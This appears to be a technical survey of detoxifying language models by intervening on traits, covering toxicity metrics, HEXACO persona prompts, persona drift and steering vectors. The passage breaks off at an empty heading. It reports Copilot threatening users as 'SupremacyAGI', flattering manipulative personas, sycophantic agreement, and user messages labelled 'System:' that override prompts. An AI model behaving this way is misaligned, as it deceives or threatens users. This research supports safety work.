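# Reducing toxic output in language models by intervening on traits

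## Toxic output, traits and how both are measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from enormous collections of web pages, books and forum posts. Some of that material is abusive, and the model learns to continue it too, so language models sometimes produce insults, slurs or threats that nobody asked for. Researchers call this toxic output, and they call attempts to reduce it detoxification. Some detoxification methods treat toxic output as the expression of a trait, such as hostility or low agreeableness, and try to weaken that trait. Developers can attempt this by changing the prompt, the numbers the model computes while it runs, its stored weights or its training.

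Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how, in February 2024, users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot shared a question that addressed it as "SupremacyAGI". Copilot's answers demanded obedience, and one threatened a user with "pain, torture, and death". The same hostility appeared across many replies and different users, so it seems to reflect a character more than a poor choice of words. A base model, which has had only its first round of training, has no default personality and imitates whatever kind of author the text suggests. Developers then train it to write as one character, typically a mild-mannered assistant, but an unusual prompt can still bring out others.

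### What counts as toxic

Toxicity means rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning language. In an experiment, toxic output is whatever the experimenters' classifier, judge or human raters score as toxic. Many experiments borrow the definition of Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs a scoring service called Perspective API: "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of a kind likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) question whether toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Jigsaw's annotation rules also let annotators label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, so it is safer to read a high score as a sign of rudeness than as a sign that people would leave. Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it attacks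 people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, so an insult about someone's cooking can be toxic without being hate speech.

Toxicity is also separate from compliance with harmful requests. A chatbot can give a harmful answer without toxic language, such as polite instructions for making an illegal drug, and it can also insult the user while refusing. Toxicity is separate from factual error too. The toxicity test in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark suite known as HELM, does not measure accuracy, so a polite falsehood can pass it.

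Social bias also needs its own test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, measured it with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two social groups. They used the ambiguous questions, where the context doesn't show which group the answer concerns, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that keeps choosing the stereotyped group is biased, even if its wording is civil. They scored sentiment separately, because a sad text need not be toxic and flattery is cheerful. They call flattery toxic in a different sense, but this report treats it as sycophancy, which is a trait.

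### What a trait is, and why one might act on it

A trait is a disposition that shows across many different prompts. A model that is rude to everyone on any subject has a trait of rudeness, but a single rude answer is not enough to show one. Psychologists define human traits either as inner causes of behaviour or as summaries of it. The summary definition is enough for describing what a language model writes. Trying to weaken hostility by changing something inside the model assumes that the trait has an inner cause, some part of the computation that affects many answers together.

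Some researchers take their traits from models in personality psychology, such as the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the later HEXACO, whose six dimensions include honesty-humility. Others write their own definitions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines "evil" as actively seeking to harm and manipulate humans out of malice, and sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. Neither definition requires rude language, so polite manipulation could score high on evil and low on toxicity. A fall in such a trait is therefore not by itself evidence that the output is less toxic.

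Human traits may not apply to software. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave personality tests to 18 models and found the results reliable and valid for some of them under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes the opposing argument that psychologists built these traits for humans and that models need their own theories. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites findings that test results change with the wording of the questions, their order and the preceding conversation. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a questionnaire does not capture the same thing as behaviour. Ratings of a model's answers to ordinary questions are therefore better evidence about a trait than the model's description of itself.

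Models also differ in which traits an intervention can change. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) rated 53 traits from 0 to 100 in two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and then amplified each trait inside the model. Of 19 general traits, such as anger, sarcasm and agreeableness, 16 started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points in Qwen3-8B, but only 7 did in gpt-oss-20b. The other 12 were already strong in gpt-oss-20b or barely changed, except for "evil", for which the model would not write the examples the method needs.

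Banning a list of words is much simpler than intervening on traits, but a model can still produce insults that contain no listed word. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested such a ban on a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 by setting the probability of every listed swearword and slur to zero. The share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell only from 88 to 81 per cent. Correcting answers one at a time also falls short, because there are always other prompts that could draw toxic output. Even among innocuous prompts, 48 per cent drew at least one toxic continuation from the unmodified GPT-2 within 25 tries.

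Further training on non-toxic web text reduced the figure from 88 per cent to 59 per cent. This drop is more consistent with a general tendency learned from the training data than with a bad vocabulary, but it does not show that the tendency is hostility or any other trait in the psychological sense. A change broad enough to affect every toxic answer may also affect harmless ones.

### The parts of a transformer

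The models in these experiments are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of these steps:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

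To generate text, the program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. The same prompt can therefore produce a polite continuation on one try and a vicious one on the next.

A language model has a stack of layers between the embeddings and the final probabilities, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and holds 4,096 numbers in that model. Every layer reads the stream and adds its result to it. Within a layer, attention heads first copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the vector for "she" can include information about a name ten words back. Each neuron then computes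 a single number from the stream and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. Because later layers read the same stream, a vector that an experimenter adds in a middle layer affects all of them.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Its weights, or parameters, are the stored numbers that determine the computation, and they stay the same until somebody trains the model further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 shows the usual process. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on chat sessions written by people, then had 40 contractors rank alternative answers and used the rankings to train the model towards the assistant character.

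### Where to intervene, and what access it takes

Each of these parts offers a place to act, and the choice often depends on what the provider of the model allows.

| Place | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions the model receives | Sending text |
| Activations | The residual stream, while the model runs | Running the model with one's own code |
| Components | Single neurons, attention heads or learned features | The same, plus a search for the right ones |
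| Weights | The stored numbers | The weights themselves |
| Training | The examples or the training objective | Weights, data and computing power |
| Next-token probabilities | The odds of each token during generation | The model's probabilities at every step |
| Finished text | Whether the user sees the answer | Reading the output |

The last two rows act on single outputs rather than traits, but they are the main alternatives to trait-level interventions. Users of a closed model can usually only change the prompt or filter the finished text. Zeng and colleagues needed open weights, but Wang and colleagues set HEXACO traits by prompt, so they could use the same method on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini as on the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B-instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-instruct.

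*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents TIDE, a method that makes small changes to the prompt's embeddings until a classifier scores the continuation as non-toxic. The paper treats the model as a black box, since TIDE needs neither weights nor internal activations. That term can mislead, because the model must accept embeddings in place of text, so TIDE cannot be used with a service that takes only text.

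### RealToxicityPrompts and its measures

Gehman and colleagues built the standard test. They took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of English web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of Perspective score, from harmless to highly toxic. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. One prompt is "I'm starting to think she's full of". About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Many later experiments, including those of Wang and colleagues and of Saglam and Kalogerias, use only a "challenging" subset of 1,199 prompts.

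Suppose there are N prompts and k continuations for each, and tᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j to prompt i. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The usual measures are then:

Mean toxicity = (1/Nk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢⱼ

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ tᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (1/N) · Σᵢ [maxⱼ tᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

Mean toxicity shows how toxic a typical continuation is. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation to each prompt, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation over the threshold. HELM's main measure is toxic fraction, the share of all continuations over the threshold. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noticed that the original paper counts a score exactly at the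 threshold of 0.5 as toxic, but its code does not.

The measures can disagree about which model is worst. For example, suppose three invented models each write four continuations for each of two prompts. All of model A's continuations score 0.40. Model B's all score 0.05 except one, which scores 0.65. For each prompt, three of model C's continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.45.

| Model | Mean toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
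|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.35 | **0.50** |
| C | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0 |

Each model is worst on one measure (in bold). Someone worried about a single severely toxic output would reject B, even though it has the lowest mean of the three.

Two methods can rank differently on different measures, as they did when Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with DeStein, an activation-steering method, on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). DeStein had the lower mean toxicity (0.087 against 0.122) and the lower maximum (0.116 against 0.156), but 6.2 per cent of prompts still drew a toxic continuation under DeStein, compared with only 0.3 per cent under TIDE. This is because TIDE stops working on a prompt as soon as the Perspective score drops below 0.5, so it optimises for the same threshold that is used to count toxic continuations.

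Expected maximum toxicity also depends on the number of samples, because extra samples can raise the maximum but not lower it. Gehman and colleagues measured 0.44 for GPT-2 without a prompt over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

### Classifiers and model judges

Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Gehman and colleagues compared its ratings with their own and found 88 per cent agreement on 100 web documents, but 80 per cent on 100 texts by GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88 per cent figure to defend the 0.5 threshold, though only the 80 per cent figure covers machine-written text.

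Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Both of these papers treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised them on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. If a text scoring 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of being toxic in such a collection, a text with the same score has about an 11 per cent chance where one text in twenty is toxic, assuming that toxic and non-toxic texts each score as they did before. Scores can still rank texts, but reading them as real-world frequencies is risky.

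Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, and researchers can run it on their own machines. It was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity as Perspective's. TIDE still did well when Saglam and Kalogerias rescored their results with Detoxify, which is a useful but not fully independent check. Other researchers use classifiers based on RoBERTa, a smaller language model that analyses text rather than generating it. These classifiers are fine-tuned on labelled comments, and their behaviour depends on which comments were labelled and by whom. All these tools make systematic errors, for instance with dialect and the names of minority groups.

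Ready-made classifiers for traits are rare, so most researchers use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and a description of the trait, and returns a trait expression score from 0 to 100. Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which gives a finer scale than a single printed number. A model's score for a trait is the mean over all its answers, in their case ten answers to each of 20 questions.

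A model used as a judge may grade its own writing too generously. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as both a subject and the judge, so they had it and GPT-4.1-mini rate the same answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two judges' scores rose and fell in similar patterns for the three traits tested. This supports claims that a trait increased or decreased, but it doesn't show that a 60 from one judge is equivalent to a 60 from the other.

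### Checks for damage

A model that produces gibberish is not toxic, so a toxicity score means little without some measure of what else changed. The oldest such measure is perplexity:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers can measure how well the altered model predicts ordinary text, or how well a second model predicts the text that the altered model wrote. Saglam and Kalogerias did the second, using a larger model of the same family. The unaltered GPT-2 Large scored 4.13, TIDE 5.53 and DeStein 8.72, so DeStein's lower mean toxicity came with noticeably less natural text. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality, however, because text that keeps repeating one phrase is very easy to predict.

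Coherence is a judge's rating, again from 0 to 100, of how intelligible an answer still is. Jin and colleagues accept a setting only if mean coherence is at least 75. They chose settings on half of their questions and tested them on the other half. In that test, the Llama-3.1-8B answers averaged 75.5 over three traits, but only one of the three traits stayed above 75.

Neither measure detects lost knowledge. Many researchers test for that with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent. A model can keep its MMLU score and still become worse at conversation, so careful researchers report more than one of these checks.

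### Why scores from different experiments do not compare

Toxicity scores can't be compared directly if they come from different classifiers, prompt sets or sampling settings. SASA, a method that adjusts next-token probabilities, did much worse when Saglam and Kalogerias tested it than in its original paper. At a temperature of 0.1, it lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity only from 0.591 to about 0.58, because one token was usually so likely that SASA's adjustments had little effect.

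The same classifier can also change over time. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective and found that the number of toxic prompts had roughly halved, from 21,744 to 11,676. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier in the meantime. Rescoring alone lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a published detoxification method, from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, and raised one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place in the HELM ranking. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring old texts together with new ones and recording the date.

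That remedy will soon be unavailable for Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which will remain available as a fixed reference. Researchers will need another classifier to score text that models write after that date, and its scores will not be directly comparable with the Perspective scores in earlier papers.

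## Assigning a personality trait in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a trait is to describe it. The experimenter places a short description of a person before the task, usually in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's messages. The weights stay as they are, but the probability of each token in the answer now depends on the description as well as on the task, so a description of a forgiving person makes forgiving continuations more likely. Deleting the description brings back the original behaviour. (Inoculation prompting also puts a trait into the prompt, but during fine-tuning, to keep the model from learning it.)

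Wang and colleagues wrote two descriptions for each of the six HEXACO traits, one of a high scorer and one of a low scorer. In the high-agreeableness prompt, they tell the model that it is a person who forgives wrongs, judges others leniently, cooperates and rarely loses their temper. The low version describes someone who holds grudges, criticises people's shortcomings, defends opinions stubbornly and angers easily. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) instead used strings of adjectives for the Big Five, such as "extremely unkind" and "extremely selfish" for low agreeableness and "extremely angry" for high neuroticism. Of the two low-agreeableness prompts, only the one from Wang and colleagues therefore includes anger, which is probably the trait that matters most for toxicity.

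The experimenters then give the model a personality questionnaire to check that it has adopted the trait. Wang and colleagues used 100 items, and the scores moved in the intended direction, with low settings pushing them towards the minimum of 1. Fitz and colleagues used 300 items, and low, medium and high prompts moved the scores towards 1, 3 and 5. This check is somewhat circular because the questionnaire covers much the same behaviour as the prompt. A model that has just been told it forgives people will agree that it does, so passing the test mainly shows that it has understood the description.

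### From personas to traits

Early experiments mostly found that prompts could make a model more toxic. In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, assigned 90 personas to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo by instructing it to speak exactly like a given person. They mostly asked it to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other target, sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the highest Perspective toxicity score. These highest scores averaged 0.11 without a persona, 0.62 for "a bad person" and 0.06 for "a good person". The probability that the model responded to a request for a toxic statement, rather than refusing, rose from 0.13 without a persona to 0.96 as "a bad person".

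The benefit of a good persona was less consistent than the harm of a bad one. On sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, "a bad person" scored 0.42, but "a good person" scored 0.09, the same as no persona. Most of the other personas were historical figures. Dictators averaged 0.40 on the first task, while businesspeople averaged 0.15. A historical figure combines opinions, vocabulary and temper, so these differences can't be attributed to any one trait.

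*The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with about 7 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned to match the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Models that leaned towards "feeling" rather than "thinking" produced less toxic text, while the difference between "judging" and "perceiving" had no significant effect. Because the traits came from fine-tuning, the result doesn't show whether assigning them in a prompt would also reduce toxicity. Psychologists have also long criticised the Myers-Briggs test, which is why Wang and colleagues chose HEXACO.

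### The HEXACO experiment

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B-instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-instruct on the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives mean Perspective scores multiplied by 100, with the high setting of each trait listed before the low one.

| Trait in the prompt (high / low) | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
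| Honesty-humility | 8.3 / 11.9 | 12.1 / 11.5 | 15.5 / 18.1 |
| Emotionality | 9.6 / 15.1 | 13.2 / 20.8 | 14.7 / 26.2 |
| Extraversion | 9.5 / 10.1 | 11.2 / 15.5 | 14.1 / 16.9 |
| Agreeableness | **6.4 / 33.0** | **9.1 / 31.8** | **10.6 / 36.7** |
| Conscientiousness | 10.9 / 15.1 | 10.5 / 15.7 | 22.3 / 23.4 |
| Openness | 8.6 / 13.0 | 11.3 / 18.4 | 17.5 / 25.5 |

High agreeableness cut mean toxicity by more than half in every model, and low agreeableness raised it well above the starting level. With high agreeableness, the average over the three models fell from 20.17 to 8.70 on the 100-point scale, a relative fall of about 57 per cent. The paper gives this reduction as "11.47%", but 11.47 is the difference in points.

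It is less clear how much of that fall came from agreeableness itself. Nine of the twelve descriptions lowered toxicity in all three models. One of them, low extraversion, described someone who feels unpopular, awkward and less lively than others. That description doesn't seem likely to make a model more polite, yet it lowered average toxicity by 6 points. Perhaps any description of a person makes the model answer as a character instead of continuing a piece of web text, and this alone removes some of the toxicity. A neutral description would have tested that explanation, but Wang and colleagues compared their prompts only with having no description.

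Comparing the high and low settings of a trait avoids this problem, since both settings describe a person. The average gap was about 25 points for agreeableness and below 9 for every other trait. This is the best evidence in the experiment that agreeableness in particular matters. However, the averages do not show how toxic the worst outputs were. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so each model gave essentially one answer per prompt, and repeated sampling could have produced something much more toxic.

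They also tested the models on 3,014 prompts from BOLD, a set of ordinary sentence openings about professions, religions, political ideologies and other subjects. Baseline toxicity was already low, at 2.6, 3.1 and 3.5 points, and high agreeableness lowered it only to 2.2, 2.7 and 2.8. Low agreeableness raised it to 4.5, 15.3 and 10.1. On ordinary text, prompting for low agreeableness can therefore increase toxicity much more than prompting for high agreeableness reduces it.

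On BBQ, the test of social bias, Wang and colleagues calculated a bias score from the model's accuracy, the number of stereotyped answers b and the number of answers other than "unknown" m:

Bias score = (1 − accuracy) · (2b/m − 1)

As a percentage, the score runs from −100, where every answer goes against the stereotype, to 100, where every answer follows it. Low agreeableness raised the average from 1.55 to 3.39 in GPT-4o-mini, from 1.50 to 6.41 in Llama and from −0.07 to 1.85 in Qwen. High agreeableness lowered it to 0.54 in GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed it in Llama (1.54) and moved it slightly further from zero in Qwen (−0.36). The paper's conclusion that high agreeableness reduces bias therefore depends mostly on GPT-4o-mini. Opposite biases also cancel out in these averages. For example, without a trait prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 8.33 on religion and −6.64 on socioeconomic status.

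### How flattery improves the score

Surprisingly, the low honesty-humility setting reduced toxicity in all three models, even though it describes a person who flatters others to get what they want, breaks rules for profit and feels self-important. In Llama, it scored slightly better than the high setting, which describes an honest and humble person.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why. In the prompt, the speaker is about to insult anyone who criticises them. With low agreeableness, GPT-4o-mini called such a critic an "absolute fool", which scored 61.2 for toxicity. With low honesty-humility, it called the critic an "absolute genius" and promised compliments, which scored only 2.39. The description of low honesty-humility had told the model to flatter, and Perspective gave the flattery a low score because it measures rudeness rather than insincerity.

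Sentiment scores make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues used VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is from a list of words and some rules. On the challenging prompts, low honesty-humility raised the share of positive texts from 35.2 to 82.1 per cent in GPT-4o-mini. They then combined the share of positive texts P, the share of negative texts N and the mean toxicity T, each between 0 and 1:

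Combined score = ½ · [P + (1 − N) + (1 − T)]

For GPT-4o-mini, this formula gives 1.03 without a trait, 1.26 for high agreeableness and 1.34 for low honesty-humility. Low honesty-humility also scores higher than high agreeableness in the other two models. Choosing a prompt by this score would therefore favor a manipulative, flattering character over a kind one. It would also increase social bias in GPT-4o-mini and Llama, where low honesty-humility raised the BBQ average. Wang and colleagues advise against using low honesty-humility to reduce toxicity, because it could lead a model to agree insincerely with users and so contribute to bad decisions.

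Agreeableness might cause a milder form of the same problem, since an agreeable character may go along with false or harmful opinions. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 275 personas to 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, then presented opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?" In 9 of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B (r = 0.87) but negative in gpt-oss-20b (r = −0.48).

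But even agreeable personas were often less sycophantic than the plain assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average sycophancy score was 0.36 without a persona and 0.05 with one, and 99.3 per cent of the personas scored below the plain assistant. In Gemma 3 1B, the average rose from 0.37 to 0.59 with a persona. Shah and colleagues detected agreement partly by matching keywords, which could miss a character who agrees in unusual words. Still, their results give little reason to think that an agreeable prompt always makes a model more sycophantic than it is without one, so a developer would have to test the particular model.

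### Effects on ability and truthfulness

Wang and colleagues did not measure task performance, which they list as a limitation. Fitz and colleagues measured it using Big Five prompts on GPT-4.1, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, but they did not measure toxicity. The evidence for the large reduction in toxicity that Wang and colleagues found therefore still comes from three models from 2024.

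Some traits that looked good or harmless in toxicity tests lowered scores on other tests. High extraversion lowered toxicity in all three of Wang and colleagues' models, but in Fitz and colleagues' experiment it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.6 percentage points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3. Low conscientiousness had only a small and inconsistent effect on toxicity, but it lowered the scores of Fitz and colleagues' models on MMLU and, by 20 to 40 points, on safety tests. The two groups used different prompts and models, so their results can't be combined exactly, but they suggest that a toxicity score is a poor guide to the overall effect of a trait prompt.

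Fitz and colleagues recommend high conscientiousness and openness but only medium agreeableness and extraversion. In Llama 4, medium agreeableness raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered MMLU by only 0.9. The recommendation conflicts with the setting that minimises toxicity, so a developer who cares about both accuracy and toxicity would need to test them together. Fitz and colleagues also warn that small changes in wording can change scores a lot, so a result for one description may not hold for a paraphrase.

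A prompt for high agreeableness also has less room to change the model than one for low agreeableness. Without a trait prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 4.13 out of 5 for agreeableness on the questionnaire. The high prompt raised this to about 4.9, while the low prompt lowered it to about 1. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in groups of cooperating models and attributes it to training that already makes them cooperative. The BOLD results fit this explanation, but on challenging prompts the two effects were nearly symmetrical. High agreeableness lowered toxicity by 11.5 points on average, and low agreeableness raised it by 13.7. Evidently, a model that rates itself as agreeable can still become much less toxic on provocative prompts.

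### Why a prompted trait can fade

All these experiments used short exchanges. In a long conversation, the description stays at the beginning while the text after it keeps growing, and the model may return to its usual manner. Researchers call this persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

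Li and colleagues suspected that attention was part of the reason a trait assigned in the prompt fades as the text gets longer. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. Real heads don't divide it evenly, but if they did, a description of 100 tokens would get half of the attention in a text of 200 tokens and 1 per cent in a text of 10,000. Steering avoids this dilution when it adds the trait direction at every token. The model's own replies may also weaken the trait, because each slightly out-of-character reply becomes part of the text that the next one continues.

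*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) measured the decline in four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each played a student with ADHD who told a friend about the school day over 28 turns. After every four turns, four model judges who had not seen the description rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54. The study also tested three kinds of correction during the conversation.

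| Correction | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder, every eight turns | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Whole description repeated, every eight turns | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| New instruction about the symptoms that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Without correction, the character had lost nearly three quarters of its measured symptoms by the end. From the eighth turn, when corrections could begin, repeating the description slowed the decline by 35 to 38 per cent, the short reminder by 22 to 27 per cent, and the tailored instructions by 87 per cent. The tailored instructions required a second model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write the correction. The effect of repeating the description wore off quickly. The score rose by an average of 0.82 points over the four turns after each repetition and fell by an average of 5.19 over other intervals.

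These figures may overstate how fast agreeableness would fade, because an agreeable person is much closer to a model's usual orderly manner than a distracted student is. Earlier work had found that low-intensity and default personas hardly drifted, so Leins and colleagues left them out. Some of the decline could also reflect the conversation, if a student who has already described a bad day has fewer symptoms left to mention. However, an agreeable assistant may face a hostile user, who gives it much more reason to change its tone than a friend asking about school does.

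A questionnaire could easily miss a model's drift from its assigned persona. Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that models keep giving answers that fit the persona when asked about it directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour drifts. The check that Wang and colleagues used at the start would therefore not be enough to show that a trait had lasted.

The model's usual manner can also change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the standard assistant character. They drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and were generally stable in conversations about coding. *ContextEcho* (2026), however, found drift in coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long, and the amount varied widely among 23 models from 10 organisations. The results could differ because *ContextEcho* used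 much longer sessions or because the two papers measured drift differently. Replacing old text in the session with a summary did not reliably restore the original character.

A later instruction can also override a trait immediately. Developers usually give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, but this priority is not absolute. Leins and colleagues delivered their corrections as user messages labeled "System:", and these affected the next reply. A user could presumably push the model in the opposite direction the same way. Their experiment did not test contrary instructions, so it doesn't show how often an agreeable character would comply with a request for abusive text.

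Where the description appears may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines long-running agents whose persona remains in the conversation but no longer has the special status of a system prompt. In one exchange on Discord, an agent seemed to return to its persona after a direct contradiction. The paper distinguishes this apparent recovery from really acting as the persona again, since a model can keep referring to a character without behaving like it.

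## Finding a trait direction and subtracting it

Steering changes the model's activations while it runs, so it doesn't depend on a description whose effect can weaken as the conversation grows. The experimenter collects hostile and friendly answers and uses the average difference in the model's activations between the two groups as the trait direction. Subtracting this direction from the residual stream at every token should make the answers less hostile. The weights stay the same, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the subtraction stops.

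This can only work if the model represents hostility roughly as a direction, so that a token's vector lies further along it when the text is more hostile. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that models represent concepts this way. Most steering methods rely on it, although *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that some researchers contest it.

### Extracting the direction

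Extraction begins with a description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes impoliteness, for example, as dismissive, condescending or brusque behaviour that leaves the other person feeling unwelcome or foolish. The researchers then wrote five pairs of opposed instructions for each trait. With a chat model, these would go in the system prompt and tell the model to be rude or considerate. But they were working with base models, which aren't trained to follow such instructions, so they described a character called Alex instead. In one version Alex has no patience for pleasantries, and in the other he takes great care over people's feelings.

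The model then responds to the same questions under both instructions. In this experiment, the questions were 20 unfinished situations for the model to continue, such as one in which somebody who has missed something basic asks Alex to explain it again. The 20 situations and five instruction pairs gave 100 combinations for each trait. A judge model rated every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenters kept only those that passed on both. Without this filter, polite continuations could end up in the impolite group and bring the two groups' averages closer together.

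For each remaining answer, the experimenter records the residual stream at a chosen layer and averages it over the answer's tokens, which gives one vector h(x) per answer. The trait direction v is the average over the n₊ answers that show the trait minus the average over the n₋ answers that don't:

v = (1/n₊) · Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) · Σ h(x⁻)

The direction v is the difference of means. Both groups respond to the same questions, so much of what they share, such as subject matter and grammar, cancels out. Any other consistent difference between the groups remains in v. If the rude answers are also shorter, v will partly be a direction for brevity, and subtracting it could make answers longer as well as more polite.

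Every layer has its own v, so the experimenter has to choose a layer as well as a coefficient. Zeng and colleagues tried at least five layers for most traits, with coefficients from 0.5 to 2.5. The best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses layer 32 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, because earlier work had found that steering usually works best about halfway through a model. A full search for Qwen3-8B took Zeng and colleagues an average of 9.6 hours per trait on one GPU.

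The search should use different prompts from the final test. If an experimenter tries 30 settings and reports the best score on the same prompts, that score will partly reflect luck. The search should also measure coherence, because a larger coefficient usually strengthens the trait but also damages the text. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the base model OLMo-3-7B towards evil, average coherence was between 56 and 72 out of 100, depending on how they extracted the direction. That is below the 75 that Jin and colleagues require, although a base model's text may be less coherent even without steering.

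The form of the examples also affects the direction. Besides descriptions of Alex, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used short dialogues and stories to extract directions for evil. The cosine similarity between directions from any two formats was below 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Even so, each direction raised the evil score in all three formats, by 10 to 13 points on average from a starting level of about 2, and eight of the nine increases were statistically significant. The directions also produced different kinds of evil, and sadism was rare when the direction came from dialogues. Changing the judge from GPT-4.1-mini to DeepSeek-V4-Flash had much less effect. For all four traits they studied, the directions obtained with the two judges had a similarity of at least 0.93.

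The model therefore has no single "evil direction", and it may have no single hostility direction either. Subtracting a direction extracted from insults might reduce threats less than it reduces insults, so the examples used for extraction should resemble the toxic output the developer wants to prevent.

### Adding, subtracting and removing a direction

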